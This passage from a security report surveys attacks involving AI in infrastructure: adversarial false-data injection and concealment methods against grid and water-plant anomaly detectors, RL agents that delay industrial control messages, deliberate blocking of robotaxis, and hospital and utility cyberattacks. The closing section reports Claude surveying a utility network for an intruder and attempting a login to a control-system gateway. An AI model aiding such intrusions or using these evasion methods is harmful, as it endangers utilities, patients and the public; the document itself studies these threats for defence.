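which is the mismatch there was before the attack. Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter described this attack, called false data injection, in 2009. It exploits an ordinary calculation and involves no machine learning, so by itself it is not an attack on AI.

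The attacker has to control the right meters and, in the original form of the attack, know how the grid is connected. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor, 2025) notes that operators can block the attack by protecting a well-chosen set of meters or independently checking some of the voltages, but that this is expensive. Attackers may need less detailed knowledge of the grid than once thought. *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the residual test can miss any false readings that obey the laws of power flow, however the attacker arrived at them, and presents a method that produces such readings from data.

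### Fooling the detector as well

A learned detector can catch some false readings that the residual test misses. The false readings in the third row of the table are consistent with each other, but a model trained on a year of data might flag them because town A never uses 62 MW at three in the morning. If a utility relies on such a detector, the attacker has to fool it too, so false data injection becomes an attack on AI.

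Chen and colleagues describe how an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could do this. Let a be the original false data and f the detector. The attacker looks for the smallest further change δ that satisfies two conditions:

f(z + a + δ) = "no attack", and δ = Hδ_c

H is a table of how much each reading changes when each part of the state changes slightly, and δ_c is a small change in the state. The second condition keeps the readings consistent, so δ does not raise the residual. The attacker is also limited to changing readings from meters they already control.

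Readings in a power grid depend on one another in a way that pixels in a photograph don't, so an attacker who changes one reading must change others to match, and some of those may come from meters the attacker can't reach. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), a study of detectors for grids, includes among its constraints the rule that as much power must leave a junction with no generator and no customers as arrives there. Readings that show a surplus at such a junction must therefore be false.

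The change must also preserve enough of the original attack to mislead the operator. If δ reduces the false 12 MW in town A to 1 MW, the detector may not raise an alarm, but the operator is hardly misled. Chen and colleagues found that an attacker had to alter or shrink a larger shift more to hide it, and that their own defence detected larger shifts more often.

Chen and colleagues ran their tests on three simulated grids with 14, 30 and 118 nodes. Detectors hardened by four standard methods classified about 90% to 99% of normal readings and ordinary false data correctly, but caught none of the tailored attacks. They then replaced the single detector with ten slightly different ones that vote, and regularly adjusted the electrical properties of some power lines so that an attacker's table H would go out of date. This defence caught more than 99% of the tailored attacks on all three grids.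 On the smallest grid, it raised the cost of generation by 0.1%.

The comparison favours the new defence because the attacker who beat the standard methods knew their current settings, while the one who lost to the new defence was using old settings. The 99% figure therefore depends on the operator changing the settings faster than an attacker can learn them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changing them every few hours is enough.

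### An attacker without a map of the grid

Most attackers would know far less than this. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has no map of the grid, knows nothing about the detector, and can read and change data from only some of the sensors. The attack uses a generative adversarial network, the same method used to alter the lung scans. The program first learns from those sensors' records how voltages and power flows change together. It then trains a generator to produce false readings that roughly follow those relationships and resemble the sensors' normal history.

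Researchers tested the attack on a simulated 300-node grid, using a year of real hourly demand data from PJM, an American grid operator. The grid had sensors at 87 nodes, and the attacker controlled 9, 26, 52 or all 87 of them. Ten machine-learning detectors checked the readings for each hour. The attack escaped detection 84% of the time, averaged over the detectors and the four levels of access, compared with 57% for the best of seven older attacks. With control of only nine sensors, it still escaped 82% of the time. The detectors had been trained on examples of all eight attacks, so the new attack did not succeed merely because it was unfamiliar.

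Some of the detectors also received a measure of how well the readings fitted the equations of power flow. This helped greatly against older attacks but little against the new one, as the results for one type of detector show:

| Share of attacks detected | Without the physics check | With the physics check |
|---|---|---|
| Random scaling of readings | 10% | 95% |
| Many-step gradient attack | 10% | 88% |
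| New attack | 13% | 19% |

False alarms make even these detections less useful, because an operator could not tell much from a single alarm. Islam and colleagues set each detector to wrongly flag about 5% of normal hours, or roughly one false alarm a day. On average, the detectors flagged 16% of the hours under the new attack. If each hour were independent, a ten-hour attack would have an 83% chance of setting off at least one alarm (1 − 0.84¹⁰), but ten normal hours would have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

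The attack distorted the operator's picture of where people were using power. The errors at individual nodes, added up without regard to sign, came to 22% of total demand, or about 4.1 gigawatts. Overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out, as in the last row of the two-town example, so the average error in total demand was about 15 megawatts in either direction. Islam and colleagues did not simulate how the generators would have responded, so the experiment does not show whether the attack would cause an overload or a blackout.

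### Hiding an attack on a water plant

The false readings are the attack in the grid experiments, but in water plants they more often hide an attack already under way. For example, an attacker who has switched off a pump feeds the detector readings consistent with the pump still running.

Much of this research uses SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant treats five gallons of water a minute in six stages and has 51 sensors and actuators, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025). For SWaT's public dataset, researchers ran the plant normally for seven days and then carried out 36 attacks over four days. In one attack, they falsified a tank's water-level reading and turned off a pump to try to make the tank overflow.

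Mustafa and colleagues altered the attack data with a white-box method that finds the readings that most influence a neural network and changes them step by step until the network classifies the data as normal. They report that detection fell significantly. But their formula does not keep the readings consistent with one another, so the altered data could show a tank filling while no water flows in. A real attacker would need to avoid such contradictions.

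They then used 112,480 of the altered samples to train new detectors, which identified the original attacks with 95% accuracy. That is only seven percentage points better than a detector that never raised an alarm, which would be 88% accurate because normal operation makes up 88% of the test data. The training samples were also altered copies of the attacks in the test, so the result gives little evidence of how well the detectors would identify new kinds of attack.

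Mustafa and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which researchers poisoned a detector while it was being trained on SWaT data, so that it would later miss attacks.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, took physical consistency more seriously. They used data from a simulated water network with 43 readings and from WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university, with 82. Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. If sᵢ is reading i and oᵢ is the network's reproduction of it, the error is

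(1/n) Σ (sᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of readings. The detector raises an alarm when the average error over a short period exceeds a level that normal data rarely reach.

Researchers compared three ways of hiding an attack from a detector that monitors a plant's readings. In a replay attack, the attacker records normal readings and plays them back later, much as the Stuxnet malware sent false readings while it damaged nuclear centrifuges. A white-box attacker knows the detector and repeatedly adjusts whichever reading contributes most to its reconstruction error. A black-box attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal. Altering the readings this way takes about five milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with a running plant.

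| Share of attack time detected | Simulated network | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 60% | 68% |
| Replay of all readings | 0% | 7% |
| Replay of the readings from one controller | 36% | 64% |
| White-box, changing the readings from one controller | 34% | 12% |
| Black-box, changing the readings from one controller | 34% | 36% |
| Black-box, seeing and changing only that controller's readings | 39% | 45% |

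A full replay works because the old readings are consistent with one another. A partial replay mixes old tank levels with current flows, and the detector may notice that they don't match. When Erba and colleagues replayed selected readings in the simulated network, they set off more alarms than with no concealment, unless they replayed at least 40 of the 43. But replaying one controller's readings in the same network cut detection from 60% to 36%, so their conclusion that replay fails if the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings is too general.

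The rates also measure the share of attack time that a detector flags, rather than the share of attacks it detects. A detector that flags only 12% of an attack may still warn the operators at least once, and a single warning could be enough.

Erba and colleagues also tried the white-box and black-box methods on the running WADI plant. They manipulated its equipment in five ways. The detector flagged four of the manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when either method was used to hide them. In this test the attacker could change every reading, and the researchers simulated intercepting the data. The detector also gave two false alarms in seven hours of normal operation.

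### Delays instead of false readings

An attacker can also disrupt a process without changing any readings. For *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a rig that uses industrial controllers to mix liquids from two tanks in a third. Their attacker delays some of the messages between the controller and the valves, so the valves open and close at slightly the wrong times. Over weeks or months, this could wear out the valves and spoil the mixture.

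Two AI agents run the attack. One decides when to strike and how long each delay should last, and the other picks which messages to hold back. They learn by trial and error in a simulation, where they try to maximise

R = αD + β(1 − C)

in which D measures the disturbance to the process, C measures how detectable the action is, and α and β set the balance between the two. AI is therefore both the attacker's tool and, in the form of the detector, part of the target.

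The team tested five neural-network detectors, which caught between 84% and 99% of attacks that delayed messages at random. Against the trained agents, the detectors caught about 70% of attacks when the agents worked slowly and had no information about the detectors, 28% to 37% when the agents had partial information, and at most 0.1% when the agents had full information.

The 70% figure overstates how well the detectors worked, because about half of their alarms in that test were false. If the test data contained equal amounts of normal and attack traffic, the detectors also flagged about 68% of the normal traffic, so they did little better than guessing.

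The physical effect was modest. In trials to choose α and β, the setting Pasikhani and colleagues adopted cut the rig's output by 4.1% and made the actuators work 7.9% more often. They expect the method to suit batch processes such as blending and dosing, where small delays are normal. In fast-moving machinery and safety systems, even a delay of a few milliseconds might be obvious.

### Between a fooled detector and a blackout

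The detectors in these experiments ran on simulated grids, public datasets and small test plants, and none was a product in use at a utility. This puts the attacks at stage one of the scale. Chen and colleagues list tests on large, real grids as future work, and name outliers in the data and communication delays among the difficulties.

The attackers also start with extensive access. Even the modest attacker in the grid study can read and rewrite the data from nine substations. Such access is plausible. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, cite the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 as proof that intruders can cause physical effects. But someone who controls a pumping station's communications may be able to switch off the pumps directly. Fooling the detector would then mainly delay discovery,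 which matters for slow damage such as worn valves but much less for damage that takes a few seconds.

The experiments also mostly leave out the plant's conventional protection. A protective relay measures the current on its own line and disconnects the line if the current is too high, whatever readings the control room receives. A float switch can stop a pump when a tank is full, even if the level sensor shows it half empty. Pasikhani and colleagues explicitly exclude detectors based on fixed physical rules, such as a rule that a tank's level must rise when water flows in and none flows out. Any of these safeguards might still stop an attacker who had fooled the neural network, unless the attacker could reach them too.

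A more direct remedy would be to authenticate the readings, so that the control room could tell if anyone had changed them on the way from the plant. Erba and colleagues expect this to stop attackers from falsifying readings in transit, but not to stop an intruder on the computer that runs the detector. It would also be expensive, because many plants still depend on decades-old devices that cannot encrypt or authenticate what they send.

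## Deliberate interference with driverless cars in service

Since 2023 people have deliberately stopped, trapped and damaged driverless cars on public streets, mostly in San Francisco, without needing any knowledge of machine learning. These were real attacks, unlike the experiments that researchers ran on cars, scans and water plants.

### Traffic cones

In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. California's utilities commission was about to decide whether the companies Waymo and Cruise could carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour, and the group wanted to draw attention to the vote. Mission Local (2023), whose reporter went out with four of the protesters one night, reported that the cars treated cones as a sign of an emergency, so a car with a cone on its bonnet stopped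 in the street until someone removed the cone, and that company staff could arrive in as little as ten minutes.

On their best night the protesters stopped about ten cars, and they sometimes stopped the same car twice. This was a small share of the fleet. *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, from KQED, reports that Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at a time that summer, and Cruise had 300 at night. Cruise told Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*, that the protest had little impact on its fleet, but warned that obstructing cars could cause congestion. Waymo called the protest vandalism and said it would report interference to the police. The reports mention no injuries. The group told its followers to choose empty cars, but members once tried to put a cone on a Waymo with dark windows and heard a woman inside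 swearing at them. In August the commission approved the expansion by three votes to one.

The reason the cones worked is not entirely clear. Waymo said the protesters misunderstood how its cars operate, but neither company answered reporters' questions about the reason. The software may have taken the cone for a sign of roadworks, or may only have detected that something was on the car. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who had studied open-source driving software, told reporters that such software can be extremely cautious because a safety violation would be so serious. As a result, a car may stop when it would be safe to drive on.

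Traffic cones were used against driverless cars again in Denver in autumn 2026. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that Waymo began offering rides there in September and that by early December the police believed one man was behind about 30 incidents. He pulls his Toyota in front of a Waymo, puts out cones to keep it there, and throws eggs at it. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the Toyota is registered to a company that provides cars for drivers at Lyft, a competitor of Waymo, but nobody has established his motive. Neither report mentions an injury. Waymo says it has had to take cars out of service and spend up to $2,000 on cleaning them. The district attorney's office saw no damage and therefore no crime, but it is collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for a legal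 way to stop him.

### Attacks on cars with passengers inside

Safe Street Rebel tried to avoid cars with passengers, but other people have blocked cars that clearly had passengers inside. According to *Incident 853* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, someone blocked the sensors of a Waymo in San Francisco on the night of 3 February 2024. Robert Moreno and his husband were inside and felt trapped. Waymo's support staff advised them to stay in the car for their safety, and the person left after a few minutes. The entry records no injury.

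In January 2026 a man attacked a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other passengers in San Francisco. SFist, a local news site summarising Fulop's account to the *New York Times*, reports that the man punched the windows for six minutes and shouted at the passengers for "giving money to a robot". The car would not move while he was close. Waymo's staff told the passengers to stay inside, and nobody took control of the car remotely. Some onlookers cheered the attacker on. The car drove off by itself when he wandered far enough away. The police later confirmed the details. The report mentions no injury, but Fulop stopped using Waymo at night.

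A more violent attack followed on 9 May. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* describes how two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson at a junction in San Francisco. One grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed still while they climbed on it and smashed its windows. Watson asked the remote staff to move the car, but they declined. He reported a possible cut from the glass, went into therapy, and said he had feared for his life.

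The attack lasted about ten minutes, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered, and could not sound the horn. The police recorded the attack as "malicious mischief". Waymo refused to give Watson its video, saying he had no proper legal justification for asking. Barmann reports that the police could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo, as the owner of the damaged car, wanted to press charges.

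In Los Angeles, five people on electric bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying the technology writer Anders Sorman-Nilsson, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. He told the *New York Times* that he felt safer than he would have in a taxi, because the car's cameras were recording and a human driver might have panicked and tried to make him hand over his wallet.

### Vandalism, and fifty bookings for one street

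Many attacks on robotaxis have little to do with AI. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people damaged at least six Waymos and burned some of them completely. Mathews (2025) reports in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that the passengers had already left the cars and that nobody from Waymo was hurt. The company withdrew its cars from the city centre. It is unclear whether the crowd targeted them because they were driverless, since it also damaged electric scooters. Slashing tyres is also vandalism that works equally well on cars with drivers. KQED reported that in 2024 San Francisco police linked one suspect to 17 slashings of Waymo tyres, and that the suspect pleaded not guilty.

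A fire in San Francisco's Chinatown on 10 February 2024 is harder to classify. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxi vandalized, set ablaze in San Francisco’s Chinatown* (2024) describes a crowd that surrounded an empty Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations, broke its windows and threw a firework inside. Nobody was hurt. According to Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won’t help build a better future*, some accounts suggest that the crowd and the fireworks had confused the car's navigation and left it stuck before the attack. If so, the car's behaviour made the attack easier, but nobody had planned to exploit it.

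In a prank in July 2025, software engineer Riley Walz gathered about 50 people at dusk on what he called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, where they all ordered a Waymo at once and nobody got in. In an account quoted by Futurism, Walz wrote that the cars left after about ten minutes and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. Waymo then stopped offering rides within two blocks until the morning. Walz announced the prank in October as the first "WAYMO DDOS". DDOS stands for distributed denial of service, a type of cyberattack (Bedigan, 2025) in which many computers usually flood a website with requests until it can no longer serve its real users.

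The comparison is fair, and it means the prank was not an attack on AI. The cars correctly drove to the address customers had given, and nothing misled their cameras or software. A company with human drivers could have sent 50 taxis to the same street. Walz thought the effect was probably much like the end of a big concert. The reports mention no injuries, and the prank mainly inconvenienced anyone nearby who actually wanted a ride that night.

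### Is it an attack on AI to stand in front of a car?

There is a case for calling it an attack on AI when someone steps in front of a robotaxi to hold it there. The person wants to stop the car from working as a taxi, and relies on the software never moving it towards someone close by. Safe Street Rebel's members, several of whom worked in technology, compared their cones to the "original notion of hacking". Similarly, if a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, someone can lock out the owner by deliberately typing five wrong passwords. Most people would call this an attack, even though the lock worked as designed. Interfering with a robotaxi may also cause real harm to a passenger, such as one who spends ten minutes in the car while two men smash the windows.

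The argument against counting a blocked robotaxi as an attack on AI is that the AI made no mistake. It detected a person and did not run them over. Protesters who sit down in a road stop human drivers in the same way, without interfering with their ability to see. Robotaxis also get stuck when nobody is attacking them. Barmann reports that Waymos blocked San Francisco streets during a power cut in December 2025, when the traffic lights were out, and again in the crowds on 4 July 2026. A tally that counted every blocked car as an attack on AI would mostly measure how often people get in the way of cars.

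A human driver who found a cone on the bonnet would get out and remove it, which a driverless car can't do. Stepping in front of a car will stop either kind, but a robotaxi will almost certainly stay put even if the person starts punching the window. A human driver may reverse, steer round the attacker or edge forward, and most attackers know this.

On this view, blocking a robotaxi is an attack on AI if the person means to keep the car stopped, which is why behavioural exploitation is one of the six kinds of attack. The cone protests and the Denver incidents clearly qualify. They put this kind of attack at stage three of the scale, deliberate use against a system in service, and also at stage five, because they recur. The 2024 incident in which a person blocked the Waymo's sensors probably qualifies too, although nobody recorded a motive.

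It is less clear whether the attackers in the two 2026 cases knowingly exploited the cars' caution. Fulop's attacker was angry about robots, but he may not have known that he was holding the car in place. The men who attacked Watson's car did stop it, but the reports do not establish whether they understood why it did not drive away. If Watson's cut is confirmed and the men did exploit the car's caution, his case would reach stage four, physical harm. Even then, the men broke the glass themselves, and the AI contributed by keeping the car where they could reach him.

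In each of these cases the car detected the obstacle and stopped, so none of them is evidence that someone can fool a robotaxi with a sticker or a laser.

Automatic labels handle the distinction badly. The AI Incident Database's machine classification of the 2024 sensor case lists the AI as the main cause, the intent as "unintentional" and the type of risk as a lack of capability or robustness. It omits the person who blocked the sensors. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Leaves Passengers Trapped During Vehicle Attacks in San Francisco*, an entry in an automated monitor of news about AI, attributes the passengers' exposure to harm to the car's cautious programming. Its AI-written explanation describes a different event, in which a car turns left across oncoming traffic.

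### Why the car stays put

Letting a car drive away from an attacker would require software that could tell an attacker from a drunk, a child or a police officer, and that software would sometimes be wrong. Waymo's chief safety officer told the US Senate that the company provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 21 million a year (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*). If someone stood close in front of the car once per ride, and the software mistook one harmless person in a million for an attacker, Waymo's cars would drive towards a harmless person about 21 times a year. SFist also raises the question of whether a car should risk hitting even a real attacker. If cars moved off whenever someone banged on the window, attackers could also use that to make them move.

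Remote staff could make the judgement instead. This might have helped Watson, but an intruder might also use a link that lets staff drive a car. Waymo refuses to have its staff drive cars remotely, which is its main answer to fears of hacking but leaves passengers with less help in an attack.

### No confirmed hacking, and an argument in the Senate

A news search in December 2026 for robotaxis that hackers had taken over or disabled found warnings but no confirmed case. In Taiwan, *無人計程車最大風險是駭客 專家：仍比人類開車安全* (林, 2026) quoted Kara Kockelman, a transport engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, who considers hacking the biggest risk but still expects driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. She described malicious software that would force cars to stop until someone fixed the problem. *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (Hong, 2026) relies on a product manager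 at the software company QNX to present cybersecurity as a serious weakness of robotaxis, but the only real incident in the article is Walz's prank.

The search did not separately cover malicious uses of patches, projected images or lidar spoofing. None appears in the reported cases from San Francisco, Los Angeles or Denver, but this is weaker evidence than the result for hacking. These attacks are also easier to miss than a man on the bonnet, since a projected image leaves no trace in the street. Waymo's cameras would probably have recorded it, but the company decides who sees the recordings, as Watson found.

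The US Senate's commerce committee discussed remote hacking at a hearing on 4 February 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026), Peña said of Waymo's cars: "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." He also said that Waymo looks for vulnerabilities, assesses the risks and reduces them. His written testimony does not discuss hacking. It cites an outside audit of Waymo's methods for showing that its cars are safe, but no security test, so the Senate had no evidence for the claim beyond his statement.

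Peña confirmed that some of the remote workers who advise Waymo's cars were in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, said the arrangement had "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". The day before, he had written to seven companies about their remote staff. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes his fear that hostile actors could seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Buddy Carter, a Republican in the House of Representatives, also raised concerns about remote staff.

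Waymo replied that these workers advise the cars but do not steer or drive them, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). About 70 are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a separate team in the United States, which deals with crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped car. If that team moves cars remotely, an intruder might be able to use the same channel, though moving a stopped car gives much less control than driving one through traffic.

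If Waymo's description is right, Markey's phrase "driver-like control" goes too far, but Peña's assurance rules out only a hacker driving the car, and leaves open whether false advice could lead a car into danger. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. However, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a finding by federal crash investigators that a Waymo passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it wrong information. Nobody had attacked the car, and one illegal manoeuvre does not show that a remote worker could make a car hit someone, but it does show that a car can act on bad advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey then asked federal safety officials to investigate and accused the companies of "a stunning lack of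 transparency".

Peña spoke only for Waymo. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, so unauthorized access to that link is a more pressing concern for Tesla's cars. Several companies said that their cars are often designed to pull over, or otherwise reach a safe state, if they need remote advice and can't get it in time. Someone who cut the connection might therefore strand many cars at once without controlling any of them, whereas a protester with a cone can stop only one.

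## Cyberattacks on hospitals and utilities, and whether they reached any AI

Criminals and hostile states attack hospitals and utilities far more often than anyone attacks robotaxis, and these attacks do more harm. The attackers usually break into ordinary computer networks, some of which also run AI systems. In each case the AI may have been the target, may have failed along with the other systems without being targeted, or may not have been involved.

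### Ransomware in hospitals

Health care reported more ransomware attacks to the FBI in 2025 than any other critical sector in the United States, but accounts of the FBI's annual report give different numbers. AHA (2026), a news item from the American Hospital Association, gives 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches, or 642 in all. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives 278 ransomware attacks and 182 breaches, which add up to 460. The association may have mistaken this total for the number of ransomware attacks and then added the breaches again.

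The lower figure also fits the previous year better. According to AHA (2025), manufacturing had the most ransomware incidents in 2024, with 258, so health care had fewer than that. Reaching 460 would have required an increase of more than three-quarters in a year, while a rise to 278 would be unremarkable.

Both figures understate the problem because the FBI counts only the complaints it receives, which The Record reports are a small fraction of all ransomware activity. The sector also includes companies that don't treat patients. One of them, the payment processor Change Healthcare, suffered the largest theft of 2024, which exposed the records of 190 million Americans.

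John Riggi, who advises the association on cybersecurity, says most of the attackers are foreign gangs, mainly Russian-speaking. He says they choose hospitals because delays to treatment endanger patients, which increases the pressure to pay. Their method works only if the hospital immediately notices that something is wrong.

### How patients come to harm

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It identifies 132 distinct harms from 59 published studies of attacks that had affected care, in 13 countries, and another 184 from unverified posts on Reddit health forums. These 316 reported harms include disruptions that clinicians on the research team judged dangerous, so the total is not a count of injured patients.

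In 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals. Straw and colleagues cite reports of one confirmed death and 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and operations. They also cite a study of cardiac arrests near a hospital under attack, in which the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. A rate of 4.5% could be one patient out of 22, so chance may have exaggerated the fall. But a fall is plausible, because ambulances had to take patients elsewhere and a delay of a few minutes can decide the outcome of a cardiac arrest.

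In these attacks, hospitals lost patient records, telephones, pagers, medication systems, anaesthetic machines, fetal monitors, digital radiology and laboratory systems. Straw and colleagues do not list any AI among the systems affected. Where digital radiology failed, any software that reads scans presumably failed too. That effect would be accidental and usually minor compared with losing access to the scans, since radiologists can read scans without the software.

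The absence of AI from the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because Straw and colleagues searched for types of cyberattack and places of care, not for AI in particular. Their search also went back to 2004, long before most hospitals had any AI. A deliberate attempt to corrupt a hospital's AI would probably have prompted its own study, but a hospital that lost its AI for a week along with its telephones might not have bothered mentioning the loss of its AI.

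### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, in one of the year's most disruptive attacks, intruders erased thousands of devices at Stryker, an American company that makes implants, hospital beds and surgical equipment and also owns an AI business. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they abused Microsoft Intune, which Stryker used to manage its staff's devices, and that Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed responsibility. The attackers said they had wiped more than 200,000 systems, according to MassDevice.

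The attack disrupted Stryker's order processing, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker acknowledged in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that some operations planned for the week of 16 March had been postponed because of delays in shipping personalised implants. Britain's National Health Service had to use a temporary ordering system. Stryker was fully operational again by 9 April, though the attack had a material effect on its results for the quarter.

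Stryker's AI business, care.ai, sells monitoring software to hospitals. Two days after the attack, Stryker said care.ai was working normally because it runs on Google's cloud, separately from the corporate network. That early statement warrants some caution, because Stryker also said in those first days that it had found no sign of malware, then corrected this on 23 March to say that the intruders had used a malicious file to hide their activity. But the later investigation, with outside experts, found no evidence that the intruders had entered customers' systems, and none of the accounts describes an attempt to reach AI.

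AI therefore seems to have played no part, partly because of how the systems were set up. A company that managed its AI servers through the same system as its laptops could have lost both to the same command, even if the attackers didn't know the AI existed.

### Reports of faulty AI devices

Studies of ransomware describe its effects on whole hospitals, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about individual medical devices that malfunction or injure someone. These reports are the nearest thing to a public record of medical AI going wrong. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) found more than 1,460 reports from 2015 to 2024 about devices with machine learning. About 92% described malfunctions and 7.8% described injuries.

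The share of reports that involved an attacker is not given and cannot be calculated from the published categories. The most common problem was a poor-quality image, with 421 reports. Another 295 named no problem, 103 described a false negative result, and 73 described readings that were too high. None of the categories listed is an attack. One report from 2024 concerned a heart monitor whose AI had dismissed an episode of irregular heartbeat as false, but nobody suggested that an attacker had caused the error.

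The share may not be zero, because the database would record a glucose meter that reads too high under "high readings" whether the cause was a faulty sensor or someone tampering with its signal. If attackers had caused ten of the 73 reports, the table would look the same. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* (Jung and Son, 2026) describes two reasons why the database can miss attacks. The codes are coarse, with categories such as "computer software problem". The duty to report also depends largely on harm to a patient, so manufacturers often handle security flaws and near misses through separate channels.

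Mitra and colleagues found a recall in the FDA's most serious class that affected more than 90,000 insulin pump users because of a possible security weakness in the pumps' remote controllers. Another recall covered more than 64,000 pumps whose settings a stranger nearby might have been able to change. Both recalls concerned possible attacks rather than actual ones. It is also unclear whether either involved AI, since Mitra and colleagues note that the automated insulin systems now on sale do not use machine learning.

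The flaws themselves are common. Mitra and colleagues examined 15 AI devices approved in the United States and judged 11 vulnerable to false data, which could cause harm ranging from loss of vision to death. They based this judgment on published attacks on similar models and known weaknesses in the cameras, meters, phones and networks that feed the devices. For eight of the 15, they guessed what kind of algorithm the device used. The findings are a reason to test the devices, but they fall short of stage two of the scale because nobody attacked a device.

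Manufacturers have not always looked for such weaknesses themselves. The makers of more than 65% of AI devices either did not explain in their summaries to the FDA how they had assessed security or used a method that Mitra and colleagues consider inadequate. Recent summaries mention security more often.

### Attacks with physical effects on industry

For utilities, the most useful count covers attacks that disrupted something physical. *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) found 57 such attacks worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells equipment for isolating industrial networks, and the report recommends such equipment. The count is more credible because a security company would not choose to announce a 25% fall in attacks. The report's prediction that attacks will rise again in 2026 and 2027 deserves more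 doubt, since it suits the company better.

Only 7 of the 57 attacks hit oil and gas, water, electricity, or metals and mining. Most of the others stopped factories or transport. The count excludes hospitals but includes attacks that affected only office computers, if production stopped as a result. Most of the 57 were ransomware, as far as Ginter and colleagues can tell. They attribute the fall mainly to changes among the gangs, more of which now steal data without encrypting it.

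The count covers only attacks that became public, so the true number is higher. Ginter and colleagues argue that it is not enormously higher, because people notice when the power goes out. They also cite a survey of 330 people in industrial security. About ten said that a security incident had degraded or stopped an engineering system in the past year, counting incidents from any cause, including staff errors.

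Attacks by states and by politically motivated hackers doubled to 14. These attackers usually want physical disruption for its own sake, whereas ransomware gangs use it to get paid. In Norway, hackers opened a dam's floodgates, and the wrong settings stayed in place for hours. In Poland, hackers briefly stopped a small hydroelectric plant. The controls at both sites were reachable from the internet.

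A more serious attack in Poland is not in the count because the power stayed on. On 29 December 2025, Russian attackers who had been inside the networks for months struck more than 30 wind and solar sites, along with a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. They erased the software on an undisclosed number of control devices, some of which may never work again. Shutting down all the sites together would not have affected the national grid, because they generated too little power.

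Ginter and colleagues do not describe AI as the target in any of these cases. But 65% of the public reports from 2025 did not explain how the attack had disrupted operations. Companies often disclosed little more than the law required: the date, whether operations had suffered and whether data had been lost. If a factory stopped because it had lost the AI model that planned its production, public reports would probably not mention the model.

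### Intruders who use AI

AI's role is much clearer on the attackers' side. The best-documented case involves a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026 with the help of two commercial AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Another security company, Gambit, had recovered the intruder's materials, and Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly programs written by AI.

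The intruder entered the utility's office network in January and had Claude survey it. Without being asked to look for industrial equipment specifically, Claude identified a gateway server between the office network and the control system as a valuable target. It then researched the product and made an automated attempt to log in. The attempt failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that the intruder had breached the control system.

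This attack used AI, but no one has reported any AI in the system it targeted. If the intruder had to mislead Claude to get its help, that would be an attack on AI, but on a model Anthropic runs rather than anything at the waterworks.

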